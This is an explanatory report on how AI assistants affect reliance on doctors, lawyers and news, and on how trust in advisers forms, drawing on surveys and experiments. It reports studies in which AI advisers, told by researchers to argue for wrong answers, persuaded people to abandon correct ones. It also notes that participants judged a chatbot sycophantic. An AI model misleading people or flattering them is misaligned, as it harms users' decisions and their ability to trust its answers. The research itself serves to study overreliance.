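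In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to look up information and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026). "Advice" here could mean help with a rash, a row with a friend or a choice of shoes, so the 68% is even weaker evidence of lost visits to professionals than the American figures on health.

Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether the loneliness came first, or whether AI companions add to human relationships or replace them. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Before AI, they would probably have taken many of their questions to a friend or parent, and were never likely to take them to a doctor or therapist.

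### Lawyers and the courts

Court records show that more American federal civil cases now involve someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, excluding cases brought by prisoners, stayed near 11% from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer, from 11.3% to 16.9%.

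The number of cases with lawyers did not fall. People may have brought claims they would otherwise have dropped, or some may have switched from lawyers to assistants while new clients took their place. In Shah and Levy's simple model, a lawyer's value to a client is the extra money the client expects to win with a lawyer plus the value of the effort the lawyer saves. Someone with a claim worth pursuing hires a lawyer if this value is at least the fee. An assistant lowers the value, because people can do more for themselves with less effort.

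The figures in this example are invented, with a fee of $5,000 in both cases.

| Expected gain | Large claim | Small claim |
|---|---|---|
| With a lawyer, after the fee | $12,000 − $5,000 = $7,000 | $3,000 − $5,000 = −$2,000 |
| Alone, after the cost of effort | $6,000 − $1,500 = $4,500 | $1,000 − $1,500 = −$500 |
| With an assistant, after the cost of effort | $7,500 − $300 = $7,200 | $1,200 − $300 = $900 |

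For the large claim, V falls from $7,500 to $4,800, which is less than the fee, so the lawyer loses a client. The person with the small claim would previously have done nothing and now files a case, which takes no work from any lawyer. Both people use the same assistant and may spend equal time with it.

New claims are the more likely explanation for most of the growth in self-representation, because the number of cases with lawyers held steady. The types of case also support this explanation. Self-representation grew in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a clear account of the facts helps a lot, and hardly changed in areas such as patents, which require long expert work.

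It is less certain how much of the growth is due to AI. A critic in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* points to rising consumer debt, and notes that filings by people without lawyers also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. That is a fair warning, but these filings rose by 52% between 2023 and 2025 alone. Using detection software, Shah and Levy also found that the share of complaints containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026, which debt would not explain.

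Signs of AI drafting in complaints do not account for the whole rise in self-represented cases. If cases with lawyers held steady, Cohen-Sasson's figures imply that about 37% of recent self-represented cases are additional. In the two broad types of case the study examined, where growth was especially strong, only 13.9% of complaints not written on a standard form showed signs of AI drafting beyond the earlier baseline. Some people may have used an assistant to find out that they had a claim and then written the complaint themselves, and detection software misses text that people have reworked. If these explanations don't account for the gap, something besides AI brought many of the additional litigants to court.

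Federal lawsuits are also a small part of legal work. State and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil litigation, and most people who need a lawyer for a will, a lease or a divorce never go to federal court. Comparable figures on how many clients lawyers see outside court do not seem to exist.

The evidence on personal finance is weaker still. The Rutgers University panel showed that people ask assistants about their own taxes and benefits, but there seems to be no good survey of what they would otherwise have done, nor any count of financial advisers' clients. An adviser's fee is hard to justify for a choice between two savings accounts, so many of these people would probably have searched the web or gone without advice. Advisers would face a greater threat if wealthier clients began to trust assistants with decisions they now pay for advice on.

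### Wider access and late care

The case that AI assistants widen access to advice is strongest for people who had no professional adviser to begin with. In the Gallup and West Health survey, 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. In a later KFF poll, similar shares gave cost or the lack of a provider as a major reason for using social media for health. For some of these people, assistants may compete mainly with social media such as TikTok.

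Most use of chatbots for health seems to come from people who can also see a doctor, and for them the assistant mainly adds a source of advice. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income Americans used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income Americans.

The main danger is that some people skip care they need. In the Gallup and West Health survey, about 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Others will have received unsafe advice without noticing, because people go to a doctor partly to find out whether a symptom matters. None of the surveys shows how many of the skipped visits were necessary. To find out, researchers would have to link people's use of assistants to their medical records and check whether those who skipped visits were diagnosed later or had more emergencies. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in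 the short term, but every patient in their analysis had seen a doctor.

Counting visits can also hide the harm. In the invented Town A, five people delay a visit they needed and 45 get advice they would not otherwise have had. If the 45 had colds and one of the five had a heart condition, the town could be worse off even though its doctors lose hardly any work. If several of the 45 had untreated diabetes and the assistant persuaded them to get tested, the town could be much better off.

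Plaintiffs who represented themselves in court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of their cases since. Some of these plaintiffs will have paid the $405 filing fee for a claim that a lawyer would have told them to drop. Judges and opponents must also respond to what they file. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI assistants, although they have not taken longer to finish.

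## Whether trust moves with time

Premise 4 is that people's trust and reliance shift toward the sources they spend more time with. If so, someone who asks an assistant about their health every week and sees a doctor once a year will come to trust the assistant more and the doctor less.

### Time, trust and weight

The premise combines three quantities that follow different rules.

| Quantity | How researchers measure it | Is there a fixed total? |
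|---|---|---|
| Time with a source | Diaries or tracking software | Yes, 168 hours a week if each moment counts once |
| Stated trust | People rate each source | No |
| Reliance weight | How far advice moves a decision | Yes, the weights in one decision sum to one |

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, surveyed 546 Chinese adults who had recently both consulted an AI system about their health and seen a health professional. The respondents rated their trust in 11 sources of health information, on questions adapted from the US Health Information National Trends Survey. Physicians averaged 3.82 out of 5, AI chatbots 3.66, family or friends 3.63 and search engines 3.26. Because each source was rated separately, someone who starts to trust an assistant does not have to rate their doctor lower.

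Displacement reasoning does apply when a person has to decide something. A patient who gives a doctor's opinion three quarters of the weight in a decision has only a quarter left for the assistant and their own judgement.

### The weight of advice

Psychologists measure reliance in judge-advisor experiments, in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of the advice is the fraction of the distance towards it that the person moved:

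weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone expects to take 10 days to recover from an operation, hears that 6 is normal and settles on 8. The weight given to the advice is (8 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

The formula fails when the adviser agrees with the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. The person may be much surer than before, but the formula can't measure that. Small gaps between the advice and the first estimate also produce odd results. Someone who first estimates 10 days, is advised 9 and settles on 8 has given the advice a weight of 2. Researchers often leave out cases with small gaps and count any weight above 1 as 1.

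When a question offers a choice of answers with no scale between them, researchers count how often people drop their own answer for the adviser's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the "switch fraction".

With two advisers, the final estimate is a weighted average of three numbers:

final = w₀ × first estimate + w₁ × doctor's advice + w₂ × assistant's advice, where w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = 1

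One decision is not enough to determine all three weights. If the doctor says 6 days, the assistant says 14 and the patient changes their own estimate from 10 to 8, the patient may have given the doctor's estimate and their own a weight of 0.5 each and the assistant's none. Weights of 0.7 for the doctor, 0.2 for the assistant and 0.1 for the patient's own estimate would also produce 8. Researchers therefore estimate the weights from many decisions.

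### Whose weight the assistant takes

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who weights each source by how precise they believe it to be. In this model, a new adviser reduces the weights of all the other sources by the same proportion. Under the strict form of premise 3, the new adviser would instead take weight only from the source most like it.

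Their experiment allows a rough comparison. As part of a university course, 69 people played city managers who had to forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. Each made a forecast, saw advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and made a final forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand, whatever its label.

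The table shows the estimated weights. The last column applies the proportional rule to the weights from the rounds in which players saw only the city's AI.

| Source | City's AI alone | City's AI and personal AI | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own first forecast | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| City's AI | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Personal AI | – | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The weight players gave the personal assistant came entirely from the other adviser, and they relied on their own forecasts as much as before, which is the strict pattern. However, the two kinds of round used different tasks, and the 95% range for the 0.65 is 0.42 to 0.79, so the match may be due to chance. Also, no round showed an assistant's advice next to a human expert's, the pairing that matters most for doctors and lawyers.

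When players saw only one adviser, they gave the personal AI and the human expert the same weight, 0.55. When Liu and Sinchaisri averaged each player's weights by the formula above, the expert's weight was slightly higher, at 0.44 against 0.41 for the AI. Neither result suggests the label made much difference.

A source's influence depends on how often people consult it as well as how much they trust it. In some rounds, players had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code, partly because many typed too slowly. If they gave the advice a weight of 0.28 whenever they saw it, its average weight over all rounds was about 0.14 with the short code and 0.07 with the long one. A little extra effort halved the assistant's influence, although nothing had made the advice less believable.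 The longer codes came later in the game, so tiredness may explain some of the drop.

### Trust among users and non-users

Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asked 5,111 American adults separately about use and accuracy. Among people who get information from each source, the last two columns count those who called it "extremely" or "very" accurate or convenient.

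| Source of health information | Use it at least sometimes | Highly accurate | Highly convenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 85% | 65% | 49% |
| People with a similar health issue | 66% | 22% | 28% |
| Major health websites | 60% | 48% | 59% |
| News organisations | 46% | 13% | 28% |
| Government health agencies | 45% | 25% | 23% |
| Social media | 36% | 7% | 40% |
| AI chatbots | 22% | 18% | 48% |

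Use of a source does not closely follow how accurate people think it is. More people consult others with the same illness than consult health websites, although website users are more than twice as likely to rate their source highly accurate. People also don't seem to replace one source with another, since 73% use at least three of the seven.

Uninsured Americans use chatbots for health more than insured Americans do. Among people who get health information from providers, 47% of the uninsured call it highly accurate, compared with 67% of the insured. Lack of insurance could cause both differences, rather than trust moving from doctors to assistants.

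Other surveys seem to show much more trust in assistants. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable information, compared with 18% of people who had not. Much of the gap between KFF's 69% and Pew's 18% in the table comes from the wording of the questions. Another 58% of chatbot users in the Pew survey called the information somewhat accurate, which brings Pew's total to 76%. Most users think assistants are fairly reliable, but few think they are as good as a doctor.

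Trust in news from chatbots is similarly split between users and non-users. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trust chatbot news, compared with 17% of everyone else. The 20% mostly reflects the views of non-users, since only about a tenth of people use chatbots for news each week. In Britain, 6% of people trust news from chatbots and 4% use them for news, Press Gazette reports.

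General trust in news has fallen to its lowest level since the University of Oxford began measuring it in 2015, with declines in 29 of 48 countries and regions. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose in the same year, as premise 4 would predict. But only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, which is too few to explain a decline on this scale. The most intensive news consumers are also more likely to use chatbots for news (18%) than people who get news once a day (7%).

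### Use that runs ahead of trust

Convenience explains much of the gap between use and trust. Chatbot users in the Pew table were far more likely to call chatbots highly convenient than highly accurate, whereas people who got information from doctors were more likely to call them highly accurate than highly convenient. When KFF asked people why they had used AI for health, 65% cited wanting quick information or support as a major reason, while only 18% cited the information being as reliable as a provider's.

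Using an assistant without fully trusting it is sensible if little depends on the answer. Someone who wants to know whether to take ibuprofen with food may accept a source that is usually right, because a wrong answer does little harm and a doctor's answer takes a week. Time spent with the assistant then grows quickly, because most questions are minor, while people still rely mainly on the doctor for serious decisions.

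People can also use a tool while disliking what it may do to society. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots, far more than in 2024, yet more adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively. The expectation question was about AI's effects in general, so the responses are a poor guide to whether people believe a particular answer.

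In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, one of the earliest comparisons of chatbots and search, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly gave 95 people either a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or a copy of Google Search. The chatbot group finished all three tasks faster, but the two groups trusted their tools about equally. The model is long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

### Advice from a person and from a chatbot

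Experiments can show what people do with advice as well as what they think of it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for, sometimes the wrong one.

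In the fourth experiment, some advisers were AI models and others were fellow participants. After the discussion, people gave the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including cases where the adviser had agreed with them from the start. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed. An AI that had been right about all four earlier questions persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a human with the same record. When the adviser had been right about only two of the four, an AI persuaded people 55% of the time and a human 45%.

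The human advisers were not experts and had found the questions as hard as everyone else did. About half the time, they had to argue against the answer they had chosen. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The comparison therefore applies better to assistants and strangers on a forum than to assistants and doctors. It also concerns questions of fact, where a fluent explanation does a lot to persuade people.

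People may believe an adviser and still not act differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person or without advice. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). But donations did not differ between the three groups.

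People who received no advice donated as much as the others, so neither adviser seems to have influenced donations much on average. Donations depend on values and income, which an adviser can hardly change in one conversation. If some advisers recommended giving more and others less, their effects could also have cancelled out. Either way, higher trust ratings did not lead to more influence on what people did.

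### When an assistant backs or contradicts a doctor

People can use an assistant to check other sources, which can change how much they trust those sources. In 48 interviews that Ding and Wang conducted before their survey, most people said that consulting AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors. One patient with stomach pain feared a virus that was in the news. Both the AI and the doctor thought recent meals were the more likely cause, and the patient became more willing to accept the diagnosis. Others used AI after a short appointment to work out why the doctor had ordered a test or prescribed a drug, which made some of them less suspicious that their treatment was unnecessary.

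Disagreement between the AI and a doctor could have the opposite effect. The AI suggested shingles as the cause of one patient's radiating pain, but a doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain. The patient lost some trust in the first doctor but still went to a doctor to settle the matter, so the AI's suggestion had led the patient to shift trust from one professional to another.

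The survey results are consistent with the interviews. On a five-point scale, people who rated AI's explanations one point higher also rated their trust in doctors about half a point higher. Ding and Wang attribute a little under half of this link to AI agreeing with the doctor and helping patients understand the doctor.

These results don't establish cause. Someone who trusts easily may rate both AI and doctors highly, and the survey asked all its questions at a single point in time. It also left out anyone who had not seen a health professional in the previous six months, including any who had stopped seeing doctors because of an assistant. The findings are good evidence that people can trust both, but they probably understate how often an assistant weakens trust in doctors.

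The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. A chatbot can therefore lower a newspaper's standing with someone who has not read it. It can also send readers to the newspaper. People who follow links from chatbots are more likely to be verifying a story or learning about its source than people who follow links from search engines or social media.

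About 42% of people who use chatbots for news told the institute that they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette. People probably overstate how often they check, since Shi and colleagues' browsing records show a referral in only about one ChatGPT session in twenty. Those sessions covered every subject, however, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A link may make an answer look more reliable even if the reader never opens it.

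### Whether long use builds trust

The case for premise 4 is strongest among frequent users. Pasquini and colleagues found that 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. A plausible explanation is that people start out cautious, find the answers useful and gradually rely on them more. If so, people who spend time with an assistant now would give its answers more weight in later decisions.

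But selection alone can produce the same gap. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, and 18 think from the start that it is highly accurate. Suppose also that 8 of those 18 become frequent users, along with 10 of the other 82. Then 8 of the 18 frequent users (44%) think it highly accurate, compared with 10 of the 82 occasional users (12%), almost exactly the shares in the survey.

Social media is a useful comparison because few of its users think its health information is good. Still, 24% of frequent users call that information highly accurate, compared with 3% of less frequent users. Frequent users of a source seem to rate it higher whatever its quality, either because they chose it out of trust or because they grew used to it.

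Population surveys suggest that AI use and confidence have risen together. In 2024, KFF found that 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots. In 2026, it found that 56% were confident in their ability to judge health information from AI tools, and monthly use of AI for health had risen from 17% to 29%. But the questions differ, and both measure people's confidence in their own judgement rather than their trust in AI. Someone can feel able to spot a chatbot's errors because they expect it to make many.

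None of these surveys followed the same people before and after they started using an assistant. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people had a short series of conversations with an AI. Trust was high from the first conversation and mostly fell when the AI turned out to be wrong, whereas the researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the AI proved reliable.

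Students in the first three experiments talked to an AI adviser that had been either right about all four earlier questions or wrong about all four. Some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table shows how often the AI then talked students out of their answer to a fifth question.

| Fifth question | Correct answers revealed? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
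|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied much less on an AI that had misled them. Without that feedback, four errors made no measurable difference to how much students relied on the AI. In the third row, two thirds of the students gave up a correct answer because an AI with a perfect record told them to, although students had on average been about 95% sure of such answers.

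Jones and colleagues estimate that students would have changed their minds anyway about 40% of the time on questions they were unsure about and 3% of the time on questions they were sure about. So even the AI that students knew had been wrong four times had some influence on their answers when they were unsure.

People had some ability to spot bad arguments. In the third experiment, when students did not learn the correct answers, the AI persuaded them in 81% of the first four conversations if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was arguing for a false claim. But those who had resisted a false claim were no more sceptical of the AI's next one. They seem to have judged each argument separately, without keeping track of how reliable the AI had been.

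A good record did help in the fourth experiment, where people always learned the correct answers. In the fairest comparison available, the AI's success rate at changing minds rose from 74% in a first conversation to 90% after four correct ones, while a human adviser's hardly changed, from 50% to 51%. Jones and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the AI's increase is only marginally significant when they use all the first conversations. The result gives some support to the idea that experience builds trust in assistants, provided people find out whether the assistant was right.

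Long use alone is therefore not enough to change trust. Five conversations in an hour can't show the effect of years of use, and the researchers had told the AI to be persuasive and allowed it to give false information. Yet feedback probably matters in ordinary life too, where it varies greatly with the subject. A programmer who runs an assistant's code may learn within seconds that it doesn't work. Someone who follows its diet advice may wait months for a result, and even then may not know whether the diet caused it.
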